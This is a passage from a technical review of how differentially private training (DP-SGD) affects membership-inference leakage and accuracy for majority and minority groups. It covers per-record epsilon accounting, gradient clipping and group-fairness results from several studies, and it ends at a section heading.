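| ACS | white / non-white | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.32 / 0.35 | 0.37 / 0.33 | 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.37 / 0.34 |
| Adult | men / women | 0.48 / 0.43 | 0.16 / 0.30 | 0.22 / 0.30 | 0.22 / 0.30 | 0.21 / 0.30 | 0.22 / 0.29 |
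| Adult | white / non-white | 0.45 / 0.62 | 0.16 / 0.38 | 0.22 / 0.35 | 0.23 / 0.32 | 0.23 / 0.36 | 0.24 / 0.37 |
| COMPAS | African-American / other | 0.99 / 0.74 | 1.27 / 1.09 | 0.60 / 0.63 | 0.68 / 0.58 | 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.61 / 0.63 |
| Biographies | women / men | 4.46 / 2.92 | 0.35 / 0.38 | 0.54 / 0.36 | 0.65 / 0.51 | 0.75 / 0.53 | 0.77 / 0.53 |

On the ACS data, men, the majority group, have a slightly larger gap than women at every privacy budget, for example 0.37 points against 0.31 at an epsilon of 10. Men also have the larger gap without privacy, so private training didn't reverse the order. The differences are tiny. If the gaps vary across seeds about as much as on the Adult data, the 0.06-point difference at an epsilon of 10 has a standard error of about the same size.

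On the ACS data, white people have a larger gap than non-white people without privacy and at four of the five privacy budgets, but non-white people have the larger gap at an epsilon of 0.5. Under private training, the two groups' gaps never differ by more than 0.04 points. On the Adult data, which also concern income, men have the larger gap without privacy, but women have the larger gap at every private budget. If that change is real, the larger gap moves from the majority to the minority under private training.

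The larger group has the larger gap in five of the six comparisons without private training, and in 15 of the 30 measurements with it, with one tie. The exception without private training is the comparison of white and non-white people in the Adult data, where the smaller group has the larger gap. This is therefore the only comparison in which private training could have reversed the usual order, and it didn't at any privacy budget.

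In the COMPAS figures, too, neither group's gap is consistently larger. Naidu argues that African-American defendants, who make up a little over half of the records, have greater privacy exposure. Their gap is larger than that of other defendants without differential privacy and at an epsilon of 1, but it is equal at 5 and slightly smaller at 10.

### Gaps that noise could produce

Naidu's method also tends to raise the figures for small groups. A group's measured gap is sometimes negative because the model, by chance, does better on that group's new records than on its training records. Naidu sets these negative values to zero before averaging. If the true gap is zero and the measured gap varies with a standard deviation of s, the average after this step is about 0.4s. Small groups have a larger s, so they get a higher average even if the model doesn't overfit them.

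The effect is large enough to explain some of the results. Non-white people make up about 14% of the Adult data, which leaves about 4,500 of them for training and 1,900 for testing. With so few records, the measured gap should vary by roughly 0.9 to 1 point from one random split to the next. A group that size with no overfitting would average almost 0.4 points, and Naidu reports 0.37 at an epsilon of 10. The same calculation for white people gives about 0.17 points, and Naidu reports 0.24. The higher figure for non-white people is therefore not evidence that their data leaked more.

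Naidu also attacked every model directly, using a simple attack that ranks a group's records by their loss. The attack's average AUC was 0.5013, so it ranked a random member above a random non-member about 50.13% of the time, where chance is 50%. Its highest AUC on any group was about 0.512 without private training, and no group's AUC was above 0.504 with it. A likelihood ratio attack might detect more leakage, but Naidu's results can't show how much or in which group.

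The AUCs, rounded to three decimals, and the overfitting gaps indicate that the same group is more exposed in 20 of the 30 private settings. They indicate different groups in seven, and one of the measures is tied in the other three. On the Adult data, the gap is larger for non-white people at every private budget, while the AUC is equal for the two groups or slightly higher for white people, as one would expect if noise produced the difference in the gaps. Naidu reports better agreement, in 32 of 36 settings, but by comparing ratios that also include each group's rate of favorable predictions. Those rates are the same in both ratios, so they can make the ratios agree even if the two measures of leakage don't.

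The direct attack has a higher AUC on the larger group in 23 of the 30 private settings, the most consistent sign in these experiments that majorities might leak more under private training. But the differences are only 0.001 to 0.003, and sampling noise alone could easily produce differences of 0.001 to 0.002. The 30 settings are also far from independent, because they come from only six comparisons on four datasets. Without private training, the larger group also has the higher AUC in five of the six comparisons and ties in the sixth. If the pattern is real, it suggests that the usual order does not hold for small networks that barely overfit, whether or not their training is private.

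### A majority that leaks more either way

The biographies are the only dataset where the difference is clearly larger than the noise. Naidu presents women as the disadvantaged group in these data, but they are also the majority. Naidu balanced the two professions, and the model labeled 86% of the men and 33% of the women as professors. Those rates can only give about half professors overall if roughly two thirds of the biographies are about women.

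At an epsilon of 10, women's overfitting gap is 0.77 points and men's is 0.53. The difference is about four times its standard error across the 50 seeds. The direct attack is weak, but it also does slightly better on women, with an AUC of 0.503 compared with 0.501 for men. Women also have the larger gap at epsilons of 0.5, 1 and 5. The order changes at 0.1, but the model is right only 56% of the time there, so the gaps are not very informative.

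Women, the overrepresented group here, do seem to leak more under private training. But the difference was much larger without privacy, when the gaps were 4.46 points for women and 2.92 for men. Private training cut the difference from 1.54 points to 0.24 and gave women the larger gain in protection, as it did for minorities in most of the comparisons by Zhong and colleagues. In both cases, the group that gained more was the one that leaked more without private training. Women's biographies may be harder to classify, since a third of the women are professors, compared with about six in seven of the men.

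### What a convincing test would need

Most of these experiments could not have detected a small reversal. When an attack is close to guessing, the difference in measured advantage between two groups has a standard error of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}},$$

where n is the number of members tested in each group, with an equal number of non-members. A reversal of 0.2 points of accuracy, typical of those in the results of Zhong and colleagues, is a difference of 0.004 in advantage. To make it twice as large as its standard error, a researcher would need 250,000 members and 250,000 non-members in each group. The Adult data have about 6,300 non-white people in total.

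A reversal would be easier to look for where private models still leak a measurable amount, which means using larger models, privacy budgets of about 8 or more, and an attack that treats each record separately. The audit by Yang and colleagues meets the last condition. A researcher could test for a reversal by running such an audit on groups of clearly different sizes and reporting the attack's advantage on each group, with error bars, under both ordinary and private training.

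## Why might private training change which group leaks more?

Adding noise can narrow the difference in leakage between a large group and a small one, but noise alone can't make the large group leak more. The most plausible cause of a reversal is that DP-SGD often learns very little about small groups, so the model may behave similarly on examples from those groups whether or not they were in the training data. Many studies have found that private training reduces accuracy more for small groups. No experiment seems to have isolated this weaker learning as a cause of a reversal, and in some results a group loses accuracy and still leaks.

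### What noise does to groups of different sizes

Suppose a hospital publishes the average blood pressure of two groups of patients, 900 in the majority and 100 in the minority, on a scale where the variance within each group is 1. To protect the patients, it adds random noise with a standard deviation of s to each group's sum before dividing by the number of patients in the group. An attacker knows what is normal for each group and wants to find out whether the data includes a certain patient, whose blood pressure is 1 unit above their group's average.

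Compared with a random patient in the same place, this one raises the sum by 1 on average. The attacker has to detect that change despite not knowing the other patients' values, which give the sum a variance of about n, or the noise, which adds s². The signal relative to this uncertainty is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n+s^2}} .$$

| Noise (s) | Signal, group of 900 | Signal, group of 100 | Distance from the average at which a majority patient is equally exposed |
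|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.033 | 0.100 | 3.00 |
| 30 | 0.024 | 0.032 | 1.34 |
| 100 | 0.0096 | 0.0100 | 1.04 |

Without noise, the minority patient's signal is three times as strong as the majority patient's. At s = 30 it is about a third stronger, and at s = 100 only 4% stronger. The majority's signal is always weaker because its n is larger and s is the same for both groups. Suleymanov and colleagues similarly describe private training as ordinary training with equal noise added to the final parameters. Their model explains why attacks get weaker, but its noise gives no reason for the majority to start leaking more.

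The last column shows how far from the average a majority patient must lie to be as exposed as a minority patient who lies 1 unit away. This distance is 3 units without noise but only 1.04 units at s = 100. Heavy noise removes most of the effect of group size, so a small difference in how unusual the records are can decide which group leaks more.

In DP-SGD, the closest equivalent of this distance is the length of a record's gradient after clipping. Records that the model predicts badly have long gradients and often come from small groups, so the minority would usually stay more exposed. However, *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 finding by Xu, Du and Wu that an overrepresented group can have longer gradients on average, for instance because its data are more complex, and can then lose more accuracy than other groups. Such a majority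 might also leak more under heavy noise, but none of these papers tested that.

### Reversals that come from the attack

An attack's results can also show a reversal when which group truly leaks more hasn't changed. Suppose that ordinary training brings the losses of members close to zero in both groups, so an attack can use one low threshold to identify members in both. Private training stops the model from fitting its data so closely. In the majority, members then have an average loss of 0.4 and non-members 0.5. In the minority, the averages are 1.4 and 1.6. All losses vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.2.

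An attacker who tunes one loss threshold on the whole population will choose about 0.45, because most records belong to the majority. The attack then has an advantage of 0.20 against the majority and almost none against the minority, whose losses nearly all lie above the threshold. With a separate threshold of 1.5, the advantage against the minority would be 0.38, so the single threshold makes the majority appear to leak more when the minority actually does.

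Zhang and colleagues describe a related problem with their private decision trees. Their attack learned which ranges of the model's output probabilities indicate membership. Noise scattered the outputs over many more values, which changed the share of each group's outputs that fell into those ranges.

Yang and colleagues compared thresholds using groups of equal size, so their results can't show whether a shared threshold favors the larger group. Naidu's direct attack often did slightly better on majorities, but a shared threshold can't explain this because the attack ranked each group's records separately.

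A score for the whole dataset can hide even complete exposure of a small group. *Limits of Per-Group Privacy Gates for Synthetic Tables* (Tapre, 2026) tested checks on synthetic tables, which are artificial records meant to stand in for real ones. Tapre, who develops a commercial product in this field, took a class that made up 3% of the data and planted all its training records in an otherwise clean table. An attack found all 741 of them in a bank's marketing data and all 1,678 in hospital data. Yet the leak averaged over everyone was only about 3%, so both tables passed a check that tolerated 5%.

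Once noise has made two groups' leakage nearly equal, chance can also determine which group appears to leak more. In the hospital example with s = 30, the attacker's advantage is about 0.009 against the majority patient and 0.013 against the minority patient. An auditor might estimate the majority figure from 900 independent trials with members and 900 with non-members, and the minority figure from 100 of each. The majority would then appear to leak more about 48% of the time.

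Even detecting whether a small group leaks at all requires a minimum number of members. Tapre calculated this minimum for an attack with a false positive rate of 1% and a tolerated leak of 5%. A group that leaks exactly 5% needs 49 members to give the attack a 95% chance of at least one hit. A group that leaks nothing needs 152 members, plus 100 non-members to set the threshold, to pass the check 95% of the time. Tapre dropped two more datasets because their rare classes had only 13 and 27 records.

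A weak attack may also miss a real difference. In *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022), a loss-threshold attack found clear differences between subgroups under ordinary training but none under private training. The attack took its thresholds from one half of the data and tested them on the other, so it avoided the bias toward small groups that Kulynych and colleagues identified. But the paper notes that stronger attacks come closer to the limit set by differential privacy, and they might still find a difference.

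### What DP-SGD costs small groups

In the hospital example, the noise that hides patients also distorts the published averages. At s = 100, the typical error from the noise is 0.11 units for the majority and 1 unit for the minority, which makes the minority's average almost useless. The minority's error is larger because the hospital divides the same noise by fewer patients.

Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov found a similar imbalance in DP-SGD in 2019. According to a summary by Demelius and colleagues, private training reduced accuracy more for some groups than for others in tasks such as guessing gender and age from photographs of faces and judging the sentiment of tweets. The 2019 study identified unequal group sizes as a main cause. Underrepresented groups produced larger gradients, so clipping removed more of what the model could have learned from them.

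Clipping can also turn a training step in the wrong direction. If gradients are drawn as arrows on a map, a batch might contain nine majority records, each with an arrow of length 1 pointing east, and one minority record with an arrow of length 9 pointing north. The sum of these arrows points northeast, so the step gives both groups equal weight. If the trainer clips every arrow to length 1, the sum points only about 6 degrees north of east, and the step does very little to improve the model's fit to the minority record.

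Esipova and colleagues call this gradient misalignment and consider it the main cause of the unequal loss of accuracy. They tested this on MNIST digits after removing most of the eights, leaving them at about 1% of the training data. They trained two models without adding noise, one with only the errors that clipping causes in the length of each step and the other with only the errors in direction. The model with length errors classified 93.5% of eights correctly, and the model with direction errors 84.1%. For twos, which had the usual number of images, the figures were 99.0% and 96.8%.

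They then trained with full DP-SGD at an epsilon of 5.9 and with their own variant, DPSGD-Global-Adapt. The variant multiplies nearly all gradients by the same factor and clips only the few that exceed a much higher limit.

| Training | Accuracy on twos | Accuracy on eights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.0% | 84.3% |
| DP-SGD | 89.0% | 26.3% |
| DPSGD-Global-Adapt | 92.0% | 65.5% |

On the map, the variant would shrink all ten arrows to a ninth of their length. The sum would still point northeast, but it would be less than a sixth as long as with ordinary clipping, and the noise would be just as large. The variant therefore preserves the signal's direction but makes it weaker relative to the noise. In this experiment, the variant improved accuracy on both digits, although eights still lost far more accuracy than twos.

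Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, derive the unequal cost mathematically for a small image classifier. They prove an upper limit on the model's loss on new records from a group g. The part of this limit that comes from privacy noise is proportional to

$$\frac{m}{\Lambda_g\,\gamma_g\,\mathcal F_g},$$

where m is the number of neurons for each class and γ is the group's share of the training data. F is the strength of the features that reveal the right label, divided by the size of the noise, and Λ is the clipping limit divided by the typical size of the group's inputs. If a group's share falls from 20% to 10% and nothing else changes, this part of the limit doubles. Weak features have a similar effect, so private training can fail on unusual records even in a large group.

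The proof assumes simplified images with one informative patch and one patch of random noise. In the experiment that tests it on artificial data, the group with the strongest features was also the largest, and the group with the weakest features was the smallest, so the results can't fully separate the effect of feature strength from that of group size. The theory also doesn't predict leakage, because it bounds the loss on new records, while leakage depends on how that loss differs from the loss on training records.

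Private training sometimes harms everyone so much that its unequal effects are hard to see. In *Chasing Your Long Tails*, Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues (2020) trained models on hospital data. For a logistic regression that predicted deaths in intensive care, the AUC, a measure of how well the model ranks patients by risk, fell from 0.82 to 0.60 at an epsilon of about 3.5. The AUC of a chest X-ray model fell from 0.84 to 0.49, which is no better than guessing. It fell to 0.51 even at an epsilon of about 174,000, which provides practically no privacy guarantee. The usual measures of fairness showed no significant extra harm to minorities, probably because the models performed so poorly for all patients.

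### How much of the cost better tuning removes

Some of the harm may come from training a private model with settings, such as the learning rate and batch size, that suit ordinary training. De Oliveira and colleagues argued in 2023 that private training need not increase the differences between groups if the trainer chooses the settings for the private model. Demelius and colleagues tested this on six datasets at an epsilon of 5, trying up to 384 combinations of settings on each.

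With settings taken from ordinary training, DP-SGD increased the accuracy gap between groups on four of the six datasets. Tuning the private model improved its overall accuracy on all six, but of the four datasets where the gap had grown, it reduced the gap only on the Adult census data and COMPAS. On COMPAS, it completely removed the gap that DP-SGD had added. Tuning made no significant difference to the gap on the other two, CelebA (celebrity photographs) and a version of MNIST with few eights.

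After Demelius and colleagues tuned both methods, DPSGD-Global-Adapt had a smaller accuracy gap than DP-SGD on the image datasets CelebA and MNIST, but not on the other four datasets. Correcting the direction of the steps, as DPSGD-Global-Adapt does, may therefore help where better settings don't. Tuning also reduces privacy, because the chosen settings can reveal something about the data.

*SoftAdaClip* (Soleymani, Dadsetan and Rudzicz, 2025) replaces the sharp clipping limit with a smooth curve. A gradient of length r gets the new length r·tanh(C/r), which never exceeds C. The paper reports that, at an epsilon of 8, this reduced differences between subgroups by up to 87% compared with DP-SGD. With C = 1, the formula shortens gradients of length 20 and 1,000 to 0.999 and 1.000, almost the same as ordinary clipping, though the paper uses these two lengths to explain how its method preserves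 differences that ordinary clipping removes. The formula mainly changes gradients near the limit, shrinking one of length 1 to 0.76. If the smooth curve helps small groups, it may do so by reducing the influence of moderately long gradients from the majority.

A different training objective can help more, but it can also lower overall accuracy. *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation* (Hansen, Neerkaje and colleagues, 2022) compares ordinary training with a method that minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst. On CelebA, with groups defined by gender and hair color, private training at an epsilon of about 1 increased the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups from 56 to 77 points under the ordinary objective. Under the other objective, private training reduced the gap from 51 to 6 points, while overall accuracy fell from 95% to 87%.

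### Does poor learning hide a group's members?

A model that has learned almost nothing about a group may reveal almost nothing about which of its members were in the training data. Suppose a privately trained model is right on 27% of the minority records it trained on and 26% of new ones, compared with 95% and 90% for the majority. An attacker who sees only whether each answer is right has an advantage of 0.01 against the minority and 0.05 against the majority. If the minority leaked more under ordinary training, private training would have reversed which group leaks more.

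Low accuracy protects the minority from this attacker only if the model also does badly on the minority's training records. If it were right on 60% of those and 26% of new ones, the same attacker would have an advantage of 0.34. Poor accuracy on new records can occur in either case, so it isn't evidence that a group is protected. Esipova and colleagues showed that models trained with DP-SGD perform badly on rare eights, but they didn't test whether an attacker could tell which eights were in the training data.

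The hospital study by Suriyakumar and colleagues gives the idea some indirect support. They estimated how much training records affected the model's predictions and found that, under private training, Black patients' records lost much of their helpful influence on predictions for other Black patients. A record that hardly affects the model is hard for an attacker to detect. But a membership attack usually relies on how a record affects the model's output for that same record, which they didn't measure.

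Tapre reports a case without private training in which a model clearly learned too little about a group. One synthetic table generator produced zero to two rows of the rare class in releases of 4,521 rows, although the class's 3% share would have meant about 136. The attack found almost no leak for that class, but the leak for the whole table was just as small, so this wasn't a reversal either.

Other results suggest that a group can lose accuracy and still leak. In the artificial data of Suleymanov and colleagues, the smallest subgroup lost between 25 and 46 points of accuracy, depending on the fairness method, but still leaked in most of their private random forests. On the COMPAS data, white defendants who didn't reoffend lost up to 49 points and still seemed to leak under nearly every fairness method, though that leakage may be an artifact of the attack.

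*Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (2026) also found that differential privacy reduced the membership signal less for high-risk groups than for randomly chosen records. This is evidence against the idea that private training generally shifts risk away from the most exposed people. However, a high-risk group isn't necessarily small, and text generators may behave differently from classifiers.

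Which group leaks more may also depend on what the attacker can see. A record that the model keeps predicting badly can produce a large gradient every time DP-SGD samples it, so it may move the parameters as far as clipping allows. A white-box attacker who sees the training updates might detect this even when the final model's outputs reveal nothing. The majority could then leak more to a black-box attacker, who sees only those outputs, while the minority leaks more to a white-box attacker.

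Researchers could test this idea by attacking the two kinds of private model that Hansen and colleagues trained. Both have the same epsilon, but one performs far better on the worst group. If poor learning makes that group's members harder to identify, the model that performs better on them should leak more about them. The test would need a further comparison, because that model's training objective also gives the group's records more weight, which could increase their leakage by itself.

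### Protection bought with accuracy

If a group leaks little because the model has learned little about it, its members are protected but lose most of the model's benefit. A hospital could protect a small group of patients just as well by leaving their records out of the training data, but its diagnostic model might then give those patients wrong diagnoses. Differential privacy is meant to let a model learn what patients have in common while hiding who they are, and here the model would have failed to learn what the group's members have in common.

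For the same reason, greater leakage about a majority wouldn't necessarily mean that the majority fared worse under private training. The model might work only for the majority. If a trainer improved the model for the minority, for example by correcting the direction of the training steps, the minority's leakage could rise again without any change in epsilon. An audit that finds less leakage about a small group should therefore also report the model's accuracy on that group's training records and on new ones. If both are close to what guessing would achieve, the low leakage is weak evidence of how well the method would protect the group once the model was useful to it.

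## Does one epsilon protect every group equally?

A single epsilon gives every group the same upper limit on its privacy loss, but actual losses can differ widely below that limit. A record that the model predicts well usually has a small gradient, so it moves the parameters less than the guarantee allows for. When researchers calculate a separate epsilon for each record, the highest values tend to be in the groups for which the model is least accurate. These groups are often small, but size alone doesn't determine how groups rank by privacy loss.

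### An epsilon for each record

To calculate the published epsilon, the trainer assumes that every sampled record has a gradient as long as clipping allows, at every step. This makes the guarantee valid for any record in any dataset. *Per-instance Differential Privacy* (2017) proposed measuring something narrower, the loss that one person incurs when a trainer applies a private procedure to a particular dataset. In *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Da Yu and colleagues developed a method of this kind for DP-SGD:

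1. At each training step, calculate the length of the record's gradient after clipping.
2. Compare the noisy sum of gradients with and without the record. With the record, the sum shifts by that length if the batch includes the record, which happens with probability q.
3. Measure the difference between the two distributions with the Rényi divergence. Its order, α, sets how much weight it gives to outcomes that are far more likely under one distribution than the other.
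4. Add up the divergences over all steps and convert the total to an epsilon.

Yu and colleagues calculate the divergence numerically. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Gradients Look Alike*, give a formula for whole-number orders. With Z for the clipped length of record i's gradient at step t, C for the clipping length and σ for the noise scale, the loss at one step is

$$\rho_{i,t}(\alpha)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\sum_{k=0}^{\alpha}\binom{\alpha}{k}(1-q)^{\alpha-k}q^{k}\exp\!\left(\frac{(k^2-k)\,Z_{i,t}^2}{2\sigma^2C^2}\right),$$

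and the record's epsilon is

$$\varepsilon_i=\min_{\alpha}\left[\sum_t \rho_{i,t}(\alpha)+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\alpha-1}\right].$$

Setting Z equal to C at every step gives the ordinary epsilon. The formula doesn't include the size of the record's group, so group size can affect the result only through the length of the gradients.

Abadi and colleagues used an example training run with a noise scale of 4, batches of 1% of the data, 10,000 steps and a delta of 0.00001. Suppose the limit C is 1, and one record's gradient always has length 1 while another's always has length 0.2.

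| | Gradient at the limit | Gradient a fifth as long |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped gradient length | 1 | 0.2 |
| Loss per step, order 20 | 0.000065 | 0.0000025 |
| Loss over 10,000 steps, order 20 | 0.65 | 0.025 |
| Epsilon, at the best order for each record | 1.26 | 0.24 |
| Highest possible attack advantage, ignoring delta | 0.56 | 0.12 |

The privacy loss per step falls by a factor of about 26, because it depends on the square of the gradient's length. Epsilon falls by a factor of only about five, because it grows roughly with the square root of the total privacy loss. The trainer would publish 1.26 for both records.

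Real gradients change during training. If a record's gradient is at the limit for the first 1,000 steps and a fifth as long afterward, its epsilon is about 0.46. About three quarters of its total privacy loss comes from those first 1,000 steps, which are a tenth of the run.

An exact calculation requires every record's gradient at every step, but DP-SGD computes gradients only for the current batch. Yu and colleagues therefore measured all the gradients a few times per pass through the data and rounded their lengths to the nearest hundredth of C. For 200 passes through CIFAR-10, the rounding shortened the divergence calculations from more than seven hours to under three seconds. For 1,000 sampled records, the correlation between the estimates and the exact values was above 0.99.

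### Which groups had the weakest guarantees

On CIFAR-10, the published epsilon was 7.8, and the epsilons of individual photographs ranged from 1.0 up to that limit. Half were above 6.7, and about 35% reached the limit. On the MNIST digits, where the limit was 2.4, the median was 0.43 and only about 3% reached the limit. MNIST is an easier task, so the model soon fits most images and their gradients become small.

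Records that the model still fitted badly at the end of training had the highest epsilons. The correlation between a record's epsilon and the logarithm of its final training loss was above 0.9 on every dataset. Groups on which the model was less accurate also generally had a higher average epsilon.

Among the CIFAR-10 classes, cats had the lowest accuracy and the weakest average guarantee. Their average epsilon was about 7.3, 44.2% higher than that of automobiles, the class with the highest accuracy. All ten classes have the same number of images, so group size can't explain this difference.

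The demographic results come from UTKFace, with about 7,000 photographs of white people, 3,500 of Black people, 2,800 of Indian people and 2,000 of Asian people. When the model classified gender, it was least accurate for Asian people, the smallest group, who also had the weakest privacy guarantee. Their average epsilon was 35.1% higher than that of Indian people, for whom the model was most accurate. Indian people were the second smallest group, but they had higher accuracy than the white majority and probably stronger privacy too, if privacy improved with accuracy for these groups as it generally did.

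The 44% difference in epsilon has little effect on the highest possible attack accuracy, which is 99.9% for a record at the cats' average and 99.4% for one at the automobiles' average of about 5.1. The difference matters more for an attacker who accepts few false alarms. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the guarantee allows a true positive rate of almost 100% at the cats' average but only about 16% at the automobiles'.

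Yu and colleagues also ran a simple attack that uses a record's loss to guess whether it was in the training data. On the privately trained models, the attack was right about 50% of the time for every group, no better than chance. On models trained without privacy, it was right for 79.7% of cats and 61.4% of ships, the class with the lowest average epsilon under private training. Cats therefore had a higher average epsilon than ships and were easier to attack without privacy, but the attack didn't show that the private models leaked more about cats.

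Differences in privacy between groups also depend on the clipping length the trainer chooses, so two models with the same published epsilon can protect groups quite differently. In a test with a small network, Yu and colleagues cut the clipping length to a third and kept the published epsilon the same. The average epsilon rose from 4.8 to 7.4 for cats and from 4.2 to 5.5 for ships, so the gap between them grew from 0.6 to 1.9. With a shorter clipping length, more gradients reach the limit, and poorly fitted groups have more gradients long enough to reach it.

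### Does the guarantee hold for the whole training run?

These individual epsilons are weaker guarantees than they appear. The length of a record's gradient depends on the current model, which depends on the random noise and batches of earlier steps. Yu and colleagues avoid this dependence by treating the observed sequence of models as fixed. Thudi and colleagues object that the models in DP-SGD are random, so the guarantee doesn't limit what an attacker can learn from the training procedure as a whole.

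The definition is also very easy to satisfy. It applies only to outcomes that contain the exact sequence of models seen in training, and the random noise makes the probability of any exact sequence far smaller than delta. The inequality would therefore hold even with an epsilon of zero. The individual figures help describe how much each record could influence one particular run, but they don't provide as strong a guarantee as ordinary differential privacy.

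Thudi and colleagues provide a proper guarantee by fixing the dataset instead of the run. They limit how well anyone can distinguish training on a given dataset from training on that dataset plus one given record. Ordinary accounting adds up the largest possible privacy loss at each step, whereas their method trains on the data several times and uses a type of average over the resulting models, giving extra weight to those that leak more.

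Thudi and colleagues tested this on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that many records had much stronger guarantees than the published epsilon, some by more than a factor of ten. Correctly classified images were better protected on average than misclassified ones, especially late in training. This supports the link between poor predictions and weak guarantees, but they didn't compare demographic groups. Strengthening the results by race would require repeating the UTKFace experiment with their method.

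The analysis also helps explain why large groups may be better protected. A record with many similar neighbors is easier to learn, because the model can learn the same pattern from them. In standard DP-SGD, the neighbors protect the record only indirectly, by helping the model fit it, which shortens its gradient. For the same reason, more noise can sometimes hurt privacy. For the best-protected tenth of the MNIST images, Thudi and colleagues found that the privacy loss was disproportionately small with the noise for an epsilon of 10, compared with the heavier noise for an epsilon of 1. A likely reason is that the model learned better with less noise, so these images had shorter gradients.

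The guarantee applies only to the given dataset. A person may lose much more privacy if an attacker can influence which other records are in the data, for example by removing that person's neighbors. *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning* (2025) applies the same analysis to deleting a record's influence from a trained model. It proves that the number of further training steps needed grows with the logarithm of the record's privacy loss, so poorly protected records take longer to remove.

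### Choosing a budget instead of measuring a loss

In other work, an individual epsilon is a limit set before training. *INO-SGD* (2026) studies this approach. Each data owner has a privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. One way to enforce the budgets is to give each owner a separate clipping length.

Another way is to sample people with small budgets less often. Kaiser, Ziller and colleagues (2026), in *Your Privacy Depends on Others*, found that this makes one person's risk depend on everyone else's choices. If many people choose strong protection, the trainer has to sample the others more often to keep the batches the same size. The trainer can adjust the noise so that everyone's guarantee still holds at the chosen epsilon and delta, but that pair is only one point on the curve of guarantees the procedure satisfies. Two procedures that agree at one point can differ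 elsewhere. Kaiser and colleagues show two versions that both guarantee an epsilon of 2 and a delta of 0.08 but allow clearly different attack advantages.

The researchers then changed other people's privacy budgets to make chosen targets easier to attack, and succeeded for 62% of the targets without breaking anyone's formal guarantee. Two groups with the same epsilon may therefore not be equally protected if the trainer samples them at different rates.

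### When the guarantee and the attack disagree

Individual epsilons don't support a general claim that majorities lose more privacy. By this measure, a majority loses more only if its records have larger gradients, which might happen if they are harder to learn. Most studies of groups measure attack success instead, and the two measures can correctly rank the same groups in opposite orders.

An attack's advantage gives a lower bound on a record's privacy loss, and the record's epsilon gives an upper bound. Suppose a minority record has an epsilon of 6 and a majority record an epsilon of 2, which limit the advantage of any attack to 0.995 and 0.76. If an attack on the model's outputs has an advantage of 0.02 against the minority record and 0.05 against the majority record, the minority record's true loss is between 0.02 and 0.995 and the majority record's is between 0.05 and 0.76, so either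 could be larger.

The accounting also assumes an attacker who sees every noisy update, whereas most group studies use a black-box attacker. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) explains that the standard analysis makes this assumption because nobody knows how to prove the guarantee for DP-SGD without it. Attackers usually see only the final model, except in federated learning, where several devices or institutions train a model together and exchange updates.

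The attacker assumed in the accounting also knows all the other records. In the earlier example of a hospital that publishes average blood pressures, the majority patient was harder to detect partly because the attacker didn't know the values of the other 899 patients. For an attacker who knew them, the noise would be the only source of uncertainty. With noise of 30 units, the signal would be 0.033 for both patients, instead of 0.024 for the majority patient and 0.032 for the minority patient. The accounting therefore leaves out the protection that people get from being one of many when an attacker doesn't know the others' records.

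Hiding the intermediate models doesn't always reduce the risk. *It's Our Loss* (2024) constructs a loss function for which an attacker who sees only the final model can learn as much as the standard guarantee allows. Few people would train a useful model with such a function, but it shows that no better general guarantee is possible without further assumptions. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) notes that several earlier tests came within about 30% of the proven epsilon, some using only the final model. These tests typically plant a mislabeled or very unusual record, so they provide little evidence of how much a model leaks about an ordinary member of either group.

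Modi and colleagues also added a filter to DP-SGD that leaves suspicious records out of training. The filter did not change the proven epsilon, but the measured epsilon fell to about zero in many of their tests. The filter could exclude unusual people from small groups, although Modi and colleagues report only a mild effect on minorities when the groups are large enough or the filter removes few records.

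The audit and the accounting can rank groups the same way. Yang and colleagues found that groups whose average gradients were large relative to the whole batch's average also leaked more in their audit, which uses only the model's outputs. This agrees with the accounting, although the accounting counts each gradient in full, while gradients that point in opposite directions cancel out in a group average.

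The studies that found larger groups more exposed don't test individual privacy accounting. Zhang and colleagues used private decision trees, which have no gradients to measure. Naidu used DP-SGD but didn't calculate individual epsilons. Yu and colleagues applied both individual accounting and a membership inference attack to the same private models, but the attack was too weak to rank the groups.

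### Why individual epsilons are sensitive

A hospital couldn't safely publish each patient's epsilon with the model. A list of patients would reveal who was in the data, and a high value would suggest that the patient was unusual. Removing the names might not help, because an attacker who has a candidate's record and the intermediate models can calculate what that person's epsilon would be and look for it in the list.

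Telling each patient only their own epsilon is safer. Yu and colleagues prove that this doesn't weaken anyone else's protection, since the figure depends only on that patient's record and on models that the accounting already assumes are public. But patients with a high epsilon might ask the hospital to delete their data, which could make the remaining patients easier to identify. If the requests came mostly from one group, the rest of that group could end up with weaker protection.

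Redberg and Wang (2021), in *Privately Publishable Per-instance Privacy*, developed ways to publish individual privacy losses with little or no further loss of privacy. Their methods apply to models simpler than neural networks, trained privately by adding noise to the objective, the function that training minimizes.

Using individual epsilons to change the training can also leak information. Thudi and colleagues consider a trainer who calculates them, drops the least protected records and trains again. The trainer's choice of records depends on the private data and affects the final model, but the original guarantee doesn't cover it.

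Publishing averages is easier. Yu and colleagues added noise to the average epsilon on MNIST, at a privacy loss of 0.1, and published 0.681 instead of 0.686. But smaller groups need more noise for the same privacy loss. If individual values can be as high as 7.8, a standard formula for the noise gives the published average a typical error of about 0.008 for 50,000 people, 0.4 for 1,000 and 4 for 100. The average for the group of 100 would be almost useless, so an auditor would need to see the exact figures in confidence or accept a higher privacy loss for that group.

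## Can privacy loss be made equal, and should it be?

Trainers can reduce the difference in leakage between groups, but the main method doesn't eliminate it, and lowering epsilon for everyone may work about as well. Training a model to make errors at equal rates across groups can raise or lower leakage, depending on how the training equalizes those rates. Equal leakage is a questionable goal, because a trainer could reach it by exposing the better-protected group more.

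### A clipping length for each group

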